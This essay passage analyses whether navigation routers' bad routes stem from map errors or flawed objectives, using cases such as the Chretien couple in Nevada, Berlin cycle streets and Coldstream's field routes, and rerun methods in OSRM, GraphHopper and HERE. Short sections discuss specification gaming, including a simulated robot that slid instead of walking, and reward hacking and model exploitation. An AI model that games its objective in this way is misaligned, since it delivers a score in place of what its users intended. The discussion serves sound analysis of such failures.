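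Treating a low total on the stored map as the router's objective is a poor way to diagnose a trip. If that were the aim, the designers could achieve it by recording every road as taking zero minutes. Correcting a closure would be pointless or worse, since it would raise the lowest total from 12 minutes to 15 without making the router better at its task. Map companies spend money on corrections because they want to reduce the driver's real travel time. The app also presents "12 minutes" as a forecast of how long her drive will take, and the driver understands it that way.

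The appeal to environment code is weaker than it looks, because "environment" usually means the place where the system acts. The DeepMind post describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues trace this to incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics. But the robot acted only in the simulator, and it did slide there. If *w* is the simulator, the robot scored well on *w*, so this is gaming by the test above. The router's car has to cross an actual river in Uttar Pradesh or North Carolina, which the map only describes. A robot that learned to slide in simulation and then fell over on a laboratory floor would be a closer match for the closure missing from the map.

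So the stated objective, scored in world *w*, is the better choice for the specification. The designers can still be to blame for relying on a bad map, but that is a judgement about their conduct and doesn't require rewriting the objective so that driving a car into water counts as success.

### The car ordered to the airport

A well-known teaching example in AI safety has a faulty objective but no map error. A passenger asks an obedient car to take her to the airport as fast as possible. In the version in *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an introduction from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, she may arrive "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit". The source is probably the physicist Max Tegmark, the institute's president. The page also compares humanity to ants whose anthill is in the way of a hydroelectric project,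 and Tegmark makes the same comparison in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, where he warns that smart, obedient machines will do literally what we tell them.

This trip scores excellently on the real road because the car arrived and no lawful or comfortable drive would have been quicker. The passenger's complaint is about what her order left out, so the fault is in the objective.

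The example is imaginary, though, and a route planner couldn't reproduce most of it. A router chooses the roads, and the driver controls the speed. Lorente Martínez points out that the designers have already excluded driving the wrong way down a road from the router's search. A router that follows its objective literally can still make only the bad choices its designers forgot to exclude, such as taking a street barred to through traffic.

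### Rat-running and the unrepaired accident

A router that sends drivers rat-running through residential streets may score well and still attract complaints. Lorente Martínez thinks that current navigation systems most likely optimize for an "Individual Legal Optimum", the best lawful route for the user. This is partly a guess, because Google doesn't disclose its algorithm. If he is right, a driver who leaves the main road and arrives five minutes sooner has zero shortfall, and any harm falls on other people. In their experiment on rat-running, Kojima and colleagues were mainly concerned with the danger to pedestrians.

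It can also fall on the drivers themselves. Lorente Martínez connects rat-running with Braess's paradox, which Dietrich Braess described in 1968. The paradox is that adding a road to a congested network can slow everyone down. Suppose, for example, that 2,000 drivers cross a town by two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and a wide stretch, which always takes 25 minutes. The narrow stretch comes first on the first route and last on the second.

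1. The drivers split evenly, with 1,000 on each route. Everyone takes 10 + 25 = 35 minutes.
2. Routers then discover a residential street that leads, in almost no time, from the end of the first narrow stretch to the start of the second. A driver can now use both narrow stretches and avoid the wide ones.
3. Even with all 2,000 cars on it, a narrow stretch takes 20 minutes, which is less than 25. Every router therefore recommends the residential street, and everyone takes 20 + 20 = 40 minutes.
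4. A driver who returns to either of the old routes needs 20 + 25 = 45 minutes.

Each driver now has the best route available, given what the others are doing, so the shortfall is zero for all 2,000 trips. But each trip takes 5 minutes longer than before. A more accurate map wouldn't help, because the routers already have the correct times. The fault, if it is one, is that the objective measures each driver's trip separately. Lorente Martínez notes that the paradox doesn't occur in every network, so rat-running sometimes moves traffic around without increasing total travel time.

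Lorente Martínez proposes that routers weigh the harm to others, and a paper by Mauro Salazar and colleagues offers one way to do this. Every driver receives the same number of tokens, which nobody can buy. Drivers spend tokens to take routes that burden other people and earn them by taking considerate ones, so they can save up for a day when they are in a hurry. In a simulation with only two routes, far fewer than a city has, this scheme achieved the best result for the system as a whole, with less discomfort for drivers than a central plan that ignored how urgent their trips were. Lorente Martínez concedes that a company that offers its users slower routes will lose them to a rival that doesn't.

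He argues that harmful behaviour may begin as an accident, in the sense that no designer intended it, but becomes a design choice once a company's designers know about it and decide not to fix it. They have then accepted the harm as a tolerable by-product of a successful service.

This claim about responsibility is persuasive when the designers know of the harm and have a workable remedy. It is less persuasive when their competitors would also have to adopt the only remedy. The claim also affects the diagnosis, because specification gaming requires a gap between the result and the intended outcome. If the company has seen the rat-running and is content with it, then from the company's point of view there is no such gap and so no gaming. The street's residents still have a complaint, but it is about the company's aims. A diagnosis of specification gaming therefore needs to specify whose intention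 the router missed.

Lorente Martínez's reasoning also applies to maps, but there it doesn't turn an error into specification gaming. If Google took no action on the report of the collapsed bridge in Hickory, as the lawsuit claims, then by this reasoning leaving the entry uncorrected would be something like a choice. The bridge route's real-road score would still be infinite, however, and the fix would still be to correct the record of the bridge.

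### The Canadian couple and the "shortest" route

People often complain that satnavs apply the word "shortest" too literally. *Enemy Mine* (2010), a blog post about a satnav its writer calls Heath, describes this fault and a second one. When set to find the shortest route, Heath will choose one with 60 per cent more turns and stops to save 40 feet. It will also send a 34-foot motorhome down a one-lane dirt road as the fastest route, because its database gives a speed limit of 65 where the vehicle can manage only 30.

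The 40-foot saving is real, so the shortfall is zero and the objective is at fault. The 13 miles of dirt road should take 12 minutes at 65 miles an hour but take 26 minutes at 30. If a paved road would have been quicker, the router failed at its own objective. But if 65 is the legal limit on the dirt road, the database is correct and the mistake is in the cost function, which uses the limit as the motorhome's speed.

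The same word appears in a much more serious case. In March 2011 Albert and Rita Chretien were driving from British Columbia to Las Vegas when their van stuck in mud in the mountains of northeastern Nevada. Albert set out on foot for help three days later and died. Hunters found Rita alive after seven weeks. Lin and colleagues count this among their route-preference cases and say the "shortest path" the couple had selected included a little-maintained road.

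Here the stated objective is distance, so J is the route's length in miles. If the forest road was rough but passable, it was the shortest route, and the fault is in the objective, which leaves out mud, snow and the lack of anyone to help. A sheriff in Oregon made this point about another couple, who were stuck in snow for three days after following their satnav. "You certainly get the shortest route. But it may not be a safe route," he told ABC News, in *GPS Strands Nevada Couple Stranded in Snow*.

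If the road was impassable that March, the real-road score is infinite and the test indicates a map error. There is some evidence that it was. SARstories News' *The Shortest Route Was a Tragic Route* (2011) reports that a sergeant from the county sheriff's office said many roads in the area had washed out or lay under rock slides and drifting snow. He spoke in May, when the couple had been missing for weeks, so some of that damage may have happened after March. Their van also had only two-wheel drive, and *w* has to describe the road for the vehicle in question, because a van may be unable to use a road that is open to a four-wheel-drive truck.

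If the couple did follow a "shortest" route, the objective and the map probably both contributed to the failure. The van didn't get through, so the route failed even as a way to cover the fewest miles. But a more detailed map might not have saved them. Recording the road as unpaved and unploughed wouldn't have changed its length, so a router that considered only distance would still have chosen it unless the map also marked it as closed.

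The driver's part in setting the objective complicates blame. The designers offered "shortest" as an option, and the couple apparently chose it. Lin and colleagues contrast such cases with earlier research on everyday navigation, in which drivers wanted more control over their routes. The people in the accident reports had too many options, at least one of them dangerous. Lin and colleagues recommend that devices warn users when a choice such as "shortest" may lead through unsafe areas. A warning would not change the objective itself, but it would give the driver a reason to choose another.

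All this depends on the route the device gave, which nobody seems to have recovered. The Associated Press, as quoted by SARstories News, reported that the couple had consulted their GPS for the shortest way to Jackpot, a town on the Idaho border. But it described what the device would have shown if they had typed in the town's name, and said only that they "apparently" followed it. Bangor Daily News' *911 tape highlights lost Canadian woman's plight* (2011) reported during the search that it was unclear which roads they had taken. The Christian Science Monitor's *13 tales of survival from around the world* blames the GPS but also says that they wanted a scenic route. Fox News carried their son's early account that they had been sightseeing on back roads. If he was right, they may have left the main road by choice, and the satnav's objective and map may both have had little to do with it.

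## Rerunning the router with the map or the objective corrected

To find out whether the map or the cost function caused a large shortfall, an investigator can correct one of them and rerun the router with the same start, destination, departure time and vehicle. If the route changes in this one-change rerun, whatever she corrected contributed to the original choice.

She should first rerun the request without correcting anything. If the router doesn't return the route the driver got, she has the wrong copy of the map or the wrong settings, and the results of her later runs won't apply to the router the driver used.

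Suppose that the planner for the trip from O to D has two faults. Its map still lists the fallen bridge as open, and its cost function counts only minutes, so the ban on the barred street has no effect. There are four combinations to run:

| Map | Cost function | Route returned | On the real road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | Minutes only | Bridge, 12 minutes | Never arrives |
| Corrected | Minutes only | Barred street, 15 minutes | Arrives, unlawfully |
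| Stale | Bans respected | Bridge, 12 minutes | Never arrives |
| Corrected | Bans respected | Ring road, 20 minutes | Arrives, lawfully |

Of the two corrections, only the one to the map moves the car off the bridge, so the map error sent the driver to the gap. But with the map corrected, the router sends her down the barred street, which reveals a fault in the objective that the faster bridge route had hidden. A company that corrects the bridge record and then checks only that cars have stopped arriving at the river will miss this fault. The investigator therefore has to compare each new route with the intended outcome as well as with the route that caused the complaint.

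The run with both corrections also catches faults that the single corrections miss. Suppose the map lacks the bridge closure and the code has no rule for closures. The router will still send cars over the bridge if the investigator corrects only the map, because no rule uses the new entry, or only the code, because the map has no closure for the new rule to apply to. From those two runs, she might wrongly conclude that neither the map nor the code was at fault.

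Sometimes either correction alone is enough. If a satnav did choose the forest road for the Canadian couple stranded in Nevada, it would have avoided that road if its map had marked it as closed. It would also have avoided the road if its objective had heavily penalized unpaved roads and its map had recorded the surface. The bad route then required both faults, so it makes no sense to ask which was the real cause.

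Reruns can mislead if the corrections are careless. Loading today's map brings in thousands of unrelated edits, any of which might change the route, so it is better to correct only the false record. The investigator should also define the corrected objective before rerunning the router. If "bans respected" means a 4-minute penalty for entering the barred street, the route through it totals 19 minutes and still beats the ring road at 20.

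### Where the switches are in real routers

Open-source routers are the easiest to rerun because anyone can read their rules. Many take their roads from OpenStreetMap, which describes each road with key=value tags, such as highway=primary for a main road. When a main road closes for a long rebuild, mappers who follow OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Tag:highway=construction* change that tag to highway=construction and keep the old class in a second tag, construction=primary.

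Tagging the road highway=construction is safer because a router with no rule for that value leaves the road out. If the mapper keeps highway=primary and adds construction=yes, a router that ignores the extra tag treats the road as open. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Key:construction* lists construction=yes as deprecated because it breaks the data for software that doesn't support it. In an OpenStreetMap diary entry, a mapper calls the same tag on an ordinary footpath "the best method to irritate data consumers".

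Routers differ in which road segments they exclude and which they only penalize. The table compares three open-source engines, OSRM (Open Source Routing Machine), GraphHopper and Valhalla, with the commercial service of the map company HERE. HERE describes its rules in *How to control routing with access restrictions* and *Traffic in routing*.

| Router | Excludes | Allows at extra cost | Ways a closure can have no effect |
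|---|---|---|---|
| OSRM | Roads under construction, proposed roads, roads barred to everyone | Local-traffic streets and most private roads | An operator edits the rules and rebuilds the graph |
| GraphHopper | Roads with the standard construction tag; anything with priority 0 | Anything with a priority between 0 and 1 | The closure has dates attached and no rule refers to it |
| Valhalla | Live closures; roads under construction | Private gates (450 seconds by default); local-traffic streets | A request switches off live closures or construction tags |
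| HERE | Live and long-term closures | Breaches of a restriction, if the request permits them (one hour by default) | A request gives no particular time or turns traffic data off |

OSRM has the simplest switch for the cost function. Its rules for cars are in a script, *Car profile*, which by default minimises "routability". This is driving time, weighted to favour certain roads, plus a very large penalty for turning from an ordinary road into a private or local-traffic one. Replacing the default with the script's inactive line for the "shortest duration without penalties for accessibility" produces the minutes-only planner of the example, which sends the driver down the barred street instead of the ring road. Both settings exclude roads under construction.

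However, OSRM applies this script when it prepares the road graph, before any request arrives, so the operator has to rebuild the graph after every change to the script. An investigator who downloads fresh map data for the rebuild changes both the map and the script. To avoid this, the investigator can use OSRM to build several graphs from one map file with different scripts. The full four-way test needs four graphs, one for each combination of two map files and two scripts.

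Two routers can also build different stored maps from the same source data. In OSRM's test table, reproduced on the software catalogue Rust Digger, a main road is unusable if it is tagged construction=yes, but usable if the value is "minor", "widening" or "no". By that rule, OSRM would probably have left out the nonexistent road in *Is it expected to route over under-construction roads?*, which GraphHopper included because the road had an unusual label.

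GraphHopper accepts changes to the cost function with each request, in a list of rules called a custom model. Multiplying a road's priority by 0 blocks it, while multiplying it by 0.1 makes the road less attractive without changing its travel time. A rule can be limited to an area that the user outlines, so an investigator can block the bridge by drawing a small box around it. This is formally a change to the cost function, but it affects the search in the same way as a closure in the map. A rule can block an open road this way, but it can't reopen a blocked one. A user who had blocked gates and private roads on his own server asked in *Is it possible to reset a server-side custom model "multiply_by": "0" per-request?* how a single request could reopen them. He suspected that it couldn't, because GraphHopper multiplies the new factor by the old one, and 0 × 1 is still 0.

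Valhalla's "recostings" option calculates how long the route already found would take under other cost settings. It doesn't rerun the search, so it can't show whether a corrected cost function would have avoided the bridge.

For a temporary closure of a couple of months, the OpenStreetMap Wiki suggests leaving the road's class alone and adding a restriction with dates, such as a ban on vehicles from 4 August to 12 October. GraphHopper used to apply such restrictions automatically. In *Make conditional access restrictions configurable*, GraphHopper developer karussell (2023) proposed removing this behaviour, and the project adopted the change in March 2024. Operators who want GraphHopper to account for temporary closures now have to add a rule for them. Without that rule, the router will still send cars down a closed road, even if a mapper has recorded the closure exactly as the wiki recommends.

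HERE's treatment of time can make a rerun misleading. By default, a request uses the current time and all the traffic data. If the caller asks for a route that applies at any time, which HERE calls planning mode, the router ignores all time-dependent data except closures lasting more than a day. Turning traffic data off removes those closures too. Amazon's location service similarly considers only long-term closures if the request specifies no time, according to AWS's *RouteTrafficOptions*. Suppose a crash closes the bridge for three hours and an investigator reruns the trip the next day without a departure time. She will get the bridge route and may wrongly blame the map, even though it included the closure at the time of the original trip.

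HERE's map has only approximate dates for seasonal closures, such as those of mountain passes, so by default the router ignores those dates and relies on traffic data to show whether the road is open. According to HERE's *Seasonal closures*, the route carries a notice that it may pass through such a closure, and users have to check for themselves. If the traffic data miss a closure after the first snow, the driver may reach a closed pass even though the map includes its seasonal closure.

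### Where a closure gets lost

If correcting the map changes the route, the investigator still has to find out where information about the closure was lost between the road and the router.

The City of Edinburgh Council built steps into Greenside Lane and closed it to traffic, but Apple Maps and Google Maps kept directing drivers there, perhaps because nobody had reported the change. Hogg (2024) reports in *Apple and Google received panicked letters from a Scottish council* that by early 2024 a Toyota Prius and an SUV had got stuck on the steps, and delivery vehicles had apparently had the same trouble. The council wrote to both companies and put up a temporary barrier while it waited. Google said it had updated its map as soon as it learned of the change. When Hogg tried both apps, neither sent drivers down the lane any more.

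Google's repair was in effect a map-only rerun, since the company presumably changed its record of the lane and left its cost function alone. The route moved, so this was a map error. If Google's account is right, information about the closure was lost at the first stage, because the council knew about the steps before any driver did. It is unclear whether the council had notified the companies before the cars got stuck. One driver's memory was out of date in the same way as the map. He told BBC Scotland that he was following his satnav and remembered that he "used to come down this way".

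A road authority that wants to report a closure needs a format that can express it. In the United States this is often the Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx), a common format for roadworks data. The federal transport department, U.S. DOT, promotes it as a way to get the data into vehicles, and in 2021 awarded about $2.4 million to 13 projects in 13 states to publish or improve WZDx feeds. A record gives the dates of the work, the positions of its two ends and its effect on traffic. *Schema Structure*, from the traffic data company Rekor, lists the permitted effects, including "all-lanes-closed" and "alternating-one-way".

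But a work-zone feed had no obvious place for a bridge that a flood had destroyed and nobody was repairing, because such a bridge is not a work zone. In February 2023 ITS JPO, an office of the same department, released a related specification with a feed for crashes, natural disasters, special events and weather.

A report in the right format can still be matched to the wrong road. OHGO's *Work Zone Documentation*, which describes Ohio's public feed, lists a field that shows whether the starting position comes from a GPS-equipped device at the site. If it doesn't, the closure might be placed on the street beside the bridge. Each entry in the feed covers traffic in only one direction, so a bridge needs an entry for each direction. Routers also number road segments in their own way, which adds another chance of error. Before loading traffic data that uses OpenStreetMap's road numbers, a Valhalla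 operator has to translate them with a table that has a separate entry for each direction of travel. A mistake in the table could close the wrong segment, or close the bridge only to northbound cars.

An old tag can also override a new one. OpenStreetMap Wiki defines access=no as a ban on everyone, to which mappers add narrower tags for any group that may still pass. The script in *Car profile* therefore checks for a tag about cars first, then motor vehicles, then vehicles, and uses the general access tag last. If a mapper adds access=no to a fallen bridge but leaves an old motor_vehicle=yes in place, OSRM will treat the bridge as open to cars. Someone who saw only the "no" might think the router had ignored the closure.

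Finally, the correction has to reach the driver. In early 2021, the navigation company TomTom had fixed its records of several Berlin streets, but its spokesperson said the new version could take up to six months to roll out, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Berlin, Google Maps and TomTom encourage car drivers to disregard the law*. Apps that store OpenStreetMap data on the phone typically update about once a month, while online services often update daily or faster. Because of this delay, the OpenStreetMap Wiki's guidance is to use the construction tags only for closures of at least six to nine months. A rerun on the company's server may therefore return a safe route while the driver's phone is still using last month's map.

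### Testing a closed system from outside

Outsiders can't swap the maps or cost functions in Google's and Apple's apps, so they have to vary the route request and infer the cause of the error. The simplest test is to request a car trip between two points on either side of the closure. If the route crosses it, they can change one part of the request at a time.

Changing the starting point can reveal a hidden penalty. Suppose the investigator varies the start so that the route by the barred street still takes 15 minutes but the time by the ring road changes. A router that adds a 400-second penalty for entering the street will stay on the ring road until that route takes more than 21 minutes and 40 seconds. If the router switches as soon as the ring road takes longer than 15 minutes, it adds no penalty. The map may lack the ban, or the cost function may ignore bans, and this test can't distinguish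 between them. The investigator can then test other streets with the same kind of ban. If the router avoids those even when they would be quicker, it can apply bans that are in the map, so the fault is more likely a missing record.

Changing the trip's time helps show where a closure is stored. A closure that affects a trip now but not one next month probably has an end date or comes from live traffic data. Google's *Available traffic options* describes a developer setting that includes or excludes traffic data. If the route avoids the bridge only when traffic data is included, the closure is probably in the live data and the underlying map still has the bridge open.

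Rerunning the route for a different mode of travel tests the access rules. A walking route can properly use the steps in Greenside Lane, but a car route should not. If an app sends cars, cyclists and walkers over a missing bridge, its map probably still includes the bridge. If it sends only cars, the problem may be in the rules for cars.

The investigator should also check what the app shows on the screen, as Padmakumar did after the Ramganga crash. An app showing the bridge as closed while still routing the car over it is only weak evidence against a map error, because the display and the route may come from copies of the map made at different times.

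Some services come closer to a true rerun. Geoapify's *How to Route Around a Road Closure or Location* explains how to keep the origin, destination and travel mode fixed and add one blocked location. The website *Closure-Aware Routing* uses Valhalla to compare a direct route with one that avoids known closures. Either could show that traffic would move to the barred street once the bridge was closed. But they use their own cost functions, so their results are only weak evidence of what Google's or Apple's router would do.

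### The Berlin cycle streets

In January 2021 AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, tested Google Maps and TomTom on Berlin's cycle streets, which are closed to cars except those of residents. Both services sent drivers along Bergmannstraße, part of which had been a cycle street since 2008. Both also ignored all or part of the restrictions on Körtestraße and Grimmstraße, which had closed to motor traffic in 2020. Only TomTom ignored the restrictions on Prinzregentenstraße, a cycle street since 2010.

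This looks just like the barred street in the example, and so like specification gaming. Dirk von Schneidemesser of Changing Cities, a group that campaigns for fairer streets, similarly compared the services to an app that tells people who want to get rich to rob a bank because that is the quickest way.

The evidence suggests instead that the map was wrong. Both companies blamed errors in their databases. Google had not sent drivers along Prinzregentenstraße, which suggests that its router could avoid a cycle street that was in its database. By 11 March Google had updated the database and no longer sent drivers along the streets in the article, though it still used other cycle streets in Germany. If Google changed only the database, this was another map-only rerun, and correcting the map changed the route.

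None of this is conclusive. A company may prefer to admit to a few bad records rather than to a router that ignores legal bans, and nobody outside Google has seen what it edited. Google might also have avoided Prinzregentenstraße because another road was quicker. But if the router's cost function had ignored bans, it would have kept using the streets after Google corrected their records, unless Google also changed the code.

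The records were hard to get right because Berlin seemed to have no central register of cycle streets. The city pointed AlgorithmWatch to a map by a city-owned company, but that map lacked at least one cycle street, and the city's own official map dated from 2011. The districts were responsible for the streets and were said to hold current maps. Checking a map against users' movements wouldn't have helped much either. In a 2017 study on Prinzregentenstraße, 97 of 100 drivers were using the street illegally, so a company's data would have shown plenty of cars and no sign of a ban.

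These results are more than five years old and don't show what either app does now. To repeat the test, an investigator can ask for a car route between the junctions at each end of a cycle street, then for the same trip by bicycle, and then for a car trip to an address on the street. A router that takes cars to the address but never through the street probably has the restriction in its data and applies it. The investigator may need to try the through trip from several starting points, because an app that avoids the street on one trip may have found a faster road.

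### Open roads that the map shows as closed

The opposite map error is to show an open road as closed, which keeps drivers off it. On 29 May 2025, the Ascension Day holiday, Google Maps showed dozens of false closures on motorways and other major roads around Hamburg, Berlin, Frankfurt and other German cities (CarSifu, *Google Maps causes 'chaos' in Germany by falsely reporting motorways closed*). The false closures lasted a few hours, and drivers looking for other routes caused traffic jams (Engadget, *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany that roads across the country were closed*, 2025). Google told Ars Technica only that it had investigated a "technical issue" and removed the closures.

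In a smaller but longer-lasting error, for more than half a day on 10 March 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed the southbound A3 motorway near Wiesbaden as closed. The City of Wiesbaden's *False Report Circulated for Hours* describes drivers leaving the motorway and filling the city's streets during rush hour. The head of the city's transport department said Google should correct such errors within minutes.

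A one-change rerun also works when the map lists an open road as closed. Suppose the bridge between O and D is open but mapped as closed, and the cost function respects bans. The router returns the ring road, which takes 20 minutes. Correcting the bridge record yields a 12-minute route, so the map error added 8 minutes. According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki, drivers are likely to have more difficulty with a closed road mapped as open than with an open road mapped as closed. That is clearly true for someone approaching a missing span at night, but a false closure on a motorway can delay thousands of people, including people on city streets who didn't request a route.

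False closures may also take longer to discover, because the error keeps away the drivers who would notice it. According to Ars Technica, Google learned of the German closures after some people drove the roads anyway and reported that they were open. On a quiet road the error can last much longer. Mackey (2023), in *Routing Problem (car)*, asked on an OpenStreetMap help site why the router did not use a road that had been finished a few years earlier. He suspected an old construction tag, and the reply confirmed that the road was still tagged construction=primary.

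## Why route search favours roads the map has wrong

Route search returns the route with the lowest total travel time, so it favours roads that the map wrongly shows as open or faster than they are. A false closure has the opposite effect and keeps drivers off a good road. In Wingate, North Carolina, a private road across a farmer's land links Old Highway 74 with Highway 74. In WSOC-TV's *‘Man could have died’*, a reporter tested Google Maps and confirmed that it sends drivers that way. The farmer put up a "Road Closed Do Not Enter" sign but still gets a lot of fast delivery drivers. A map with no record that the road is private is enough to produce this route, even though it looks like an attempt to cheat.

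### The optimiser's curse

Suppose that ten routes each truly take 20 minutes. The map's time for each has a random error, drawn from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2 minutes, so about two-thirds of the stored times lie between 18 and 22. The errors are independent of one another. The router returns the route with the lowest stored time, and the lowest of ten such draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the middle. The average time shown to the driver is therefore

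20 − 1.54 × 2 ≈ 16.9 minutes

and she arrives about three minutes later than the app told her, although the map's times are correct on average.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, named this effect. They were writing about decision analysis, in which an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the highest. Converted to routes that truly take 20 minutes, their figures look like this:

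| Number of equally good routes | Average stored time of the route returned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 18.3 |
| 5 | 17.7 |
| 10 | 16.9 |

The effect does not depend on the bell curve. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof, which carries over to routes in the notation used earlier. Let *c* be the route that the router returns and *b* the route that is truly fastest. Averaged over the map's random errors,

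J(c, m) ≤ J(b, m) = J(b, w) ≤ J(c, w)

The first step holds because *c* has the lowest time on the map, the second because the errors on *b* average out to zero, and the third because no route is truly faster than *b*. So the returned route's stored time is, on average, no higher than its real time. This assumes only that each route's stored time is right on average.

The gap also depends on how much the routes' true times differ, and it is largest when they are equal. If three routes truly take 18, 20 and 22 minutes, the router picks the fastest one 73 per cent of the time, and the route it returns takes about 1.1 minutes longer than its stored time. For three equal routes, the gap is 1.7 minutes. These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) issued because a mistake in their simulation had put the 1.1-minute gap at less than half that size.

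The gap also depends on whether the map's errors are independent. Suppose two routes truly take 20 minutes and the map lists each as either 18 or 22, with equal chances. If the errors are independent, at least one route shows 18 three times out of four, and the lower stored time averages 19. If both errors always go in the same direction, it averages 20 and the gap disappears. Real errors probably fall between these cases. Competing routes often share segments, and *Low-Rank Denoising for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) notes that congestion, weather and demand change the costs of many segments together. The three-minute gap is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for any real app.

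In the ten-route example, the curse makes only the forecast wrong. Every route takes 20 minutes, so the shortfall is zero whichever one the router picks. The choice suffers when the map is less accurate for some routes than for others. Suppose the main road takes 20 minutes and the map shows exactly that. Five back-road routes each take 24 minutes, but the map's estimates for them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. Each back road then has a 16 per cent chance of showing less than 20 minutes. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58 per cent, and the router then picks a route that is 4 minutes slower than the main road. If the standard deviation were 1 minute, it would almost never do so.

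### A phantom bridge on one route in fifty

If a map includes a bridge that doesn't exist, its stored times aren't even right on average, because the stored crossing time is 2 minutes and the true one is infinite. Suppose that fifty routes connect two towns and one of them uses such a bridge. A driver who picked routes at random would end up at the river on 2 per cent of trips. But if the bridge route has the lowest stored time, an exact search returns it for every request and sends every driver to the river. If a real route has a lower stored time than the bridge route, the search never returns the bridge route and the error does no harm on that trip.

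The first section's estimate of the odds that a whole route is right was too high. It assumed that the planner was no more likely to choose a wrong segment than a correct one. But false links often cross places where no real road does, such as a river or a field, so they can save a lot of time on the map, which makes the planner more likely to choose them.

### Closing the main road

A false link can stay in a map for years without affecting anyone. Suppose a router respects street bans, and drivers can get from O to D in 12 minutes by a bridge or 20 minutes by a ring road. The map also wrongly lists a farm track as a public road that takes 18 minutes. While the bridge is open, every driver takes it. When the highway department closes the bridge for repairs and the map company correctly records the closure, the router starts sending drivers down the farm track because it now has the shortest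 listed time.

This can mislead an investigator who uses one-change reruns. If she removes the closure, the route moves back to the bridge, and she might conclude that the closure record was at fault. This is another reason to correct only false records.

Something similar seems to have happened in Coldstream, British Columbia. The municipality closed Aberdeen Road to through traffic on 2 February 2026 for sewer works and expected the closure to last until 1 October, according to the District of Coldstream's *Aberdeen Road Closure Begins Monday, February 2*. Later that month, Google Maps was directing drivers through private property and open fields to reach four streets and a park off Aberdeen Road, according to Vernon Matters' *Google Maps showing incorrect routes around Aberdeen Rd. closure* (2026). The District warned in its *Aberdeen Road Closure Update* that these routes were neither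 legal nor safe, and that the only way in was by Aberdeen Road from Highway 6.

The routes across fields point to a map error, because a planner can only send cars along segments in its map, whatever its cost function. The false links were probably there before the closure, but the planner had no reason to use them while Aberdeen Road was quicker. The map's record of the closure may also have been wrong. The District still allowed local access through the construction zone, so a resident of Rendell Drive could lawfully drive in from Highway 6. If the map showed Aberdeen Road as closed to everyone, it left out the only lawful route, and a route across a field might have been the only one left. In that case, correcting either record would have helped, but deleting only the field links might have left residents with no route.

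The evidence doesn't settle this. Officials also told people not to park and walk across private property, so some routes may have stopped at a nearby road and left the last stretch to the driver. They didn't explain how the links got into the map or report that any car had got stuck. Castanet's *Coldstream warning drivers Google Maps is giving them bad directions* repeats the District's notice almost word for word, so it isn't independent evidence. Vernon Matters did publish a Google Maps image of one of the wrong routes.

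Closing a main road usually pushes the search towards minor roads, where the data are probably poorest. Fewer cars use them, so a map company gets fewer speed measurements and fewer complaints, and it may give those complaints low priority, as the former Google Maps employee's account suggested. Matsypura, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Learning Shortest Paths When Data is Scarce*, study planners with many simulated travel times but few real ones. They warn that the best path in a simulator can be substantially worse on the real network, even when the simulator looks accurate on average, and that estimates for segments with few measurements are unreliable. This support is indirect, because they do not compare main roads with minor ones.

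Their remedy is to correct each segment's time using measurements from similar segments nearby or elsewhere. This should help with a back road whose stored speed is too high, but it would not help with a bridge that exists only on the map, because that bridge would get a plausible crossing time from the real bridges around it.

Drivers have got into trouble on such detours. When rock slides closed Highway 97 between Summerland and Peachland, also in British Columbia, the official detour used other highways, but police and rescuers had to help several drivers stranded on back-country roads and turned dozens of other vehicles around. According to iNFOnews.ca's *Police warn drivers not to follow Google Maps*, almost everyone the officers spoke to mentioned the app.

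A false closure can do the same. In September 2026 Google Maps wrongly showed part of the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed and sent traffic along the U163, a single-track road with no passing places. Clubic's *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* reports that motorhomes and a coach used the road, and that drivers had to reverse when they met. One resident's drive took almost 45 minutes instead of the usual ten or so. The U163 exists, so the map may have been wrong only about the A9.

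### Is this exploitation?

Researchers who build AI planners use the term "model exploitation" for plans that succeed only because the world model is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two models as exploitable if, for some courses of action A and B, one model scores A strictly above B and the other scores B strictly above A. The stored map and the real road network meet this definition. On the map, the missing bridge ranks above the ring road because it takes 12 minutes instead of 20, but in reality the ring road is better. Snow that adds 10 minutes to every route doesn't meet the definition, because the ranking stays the same. The ten equally good routes don't meet it either, because none is truly better than another.

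The definition does not mention intent, so the term fits a router well. Route search favours the map's errors. If the map shows a bridge that cars can't cross, the router might send a thousand drivers to the river, where choosing routes at random would send twenty. A better search makes the problem worse, as it can with a loophole in an objective, because a weaker search might miss the bridge and return the ring road instead.

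The paper also proves that any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking, a term close to specification gaming, in which an agent does well on a faulty reward. The proof keeps one model of the world and constructs a second reward that favours the plan that scored better under the other model. This is weak evidence about what went wrong on a trip, because the second reward need not be one that anybody wrote. Not every case of reward hacking can be rewritten as model exploitation. If an agent earns points only for which button it presses, two rewards can disagree about the best button, but no error about the rest of the world could change either ranking.

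The objection to the word "exploitation" is that it implies the router has detected the map error and benefits from it. The search cannot compare the map with the road, so it would return the same route if the bridge were standing. The route also does nothing to advance the stated objective, because the driver never arrives, whereas driving down the barred street does save her time.

For diagnosis, the objection is the stronger argument. "Exploitation" fairly describes a pattern across many trips, where false shortcuts appear in routes far more often than their share of the map would predict. But the term doesn't identify the fault on any one trip, and an investigator who takes it as a sign of a bad objective will fix the objective instead of the map.

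### Planners that use a learned simulator

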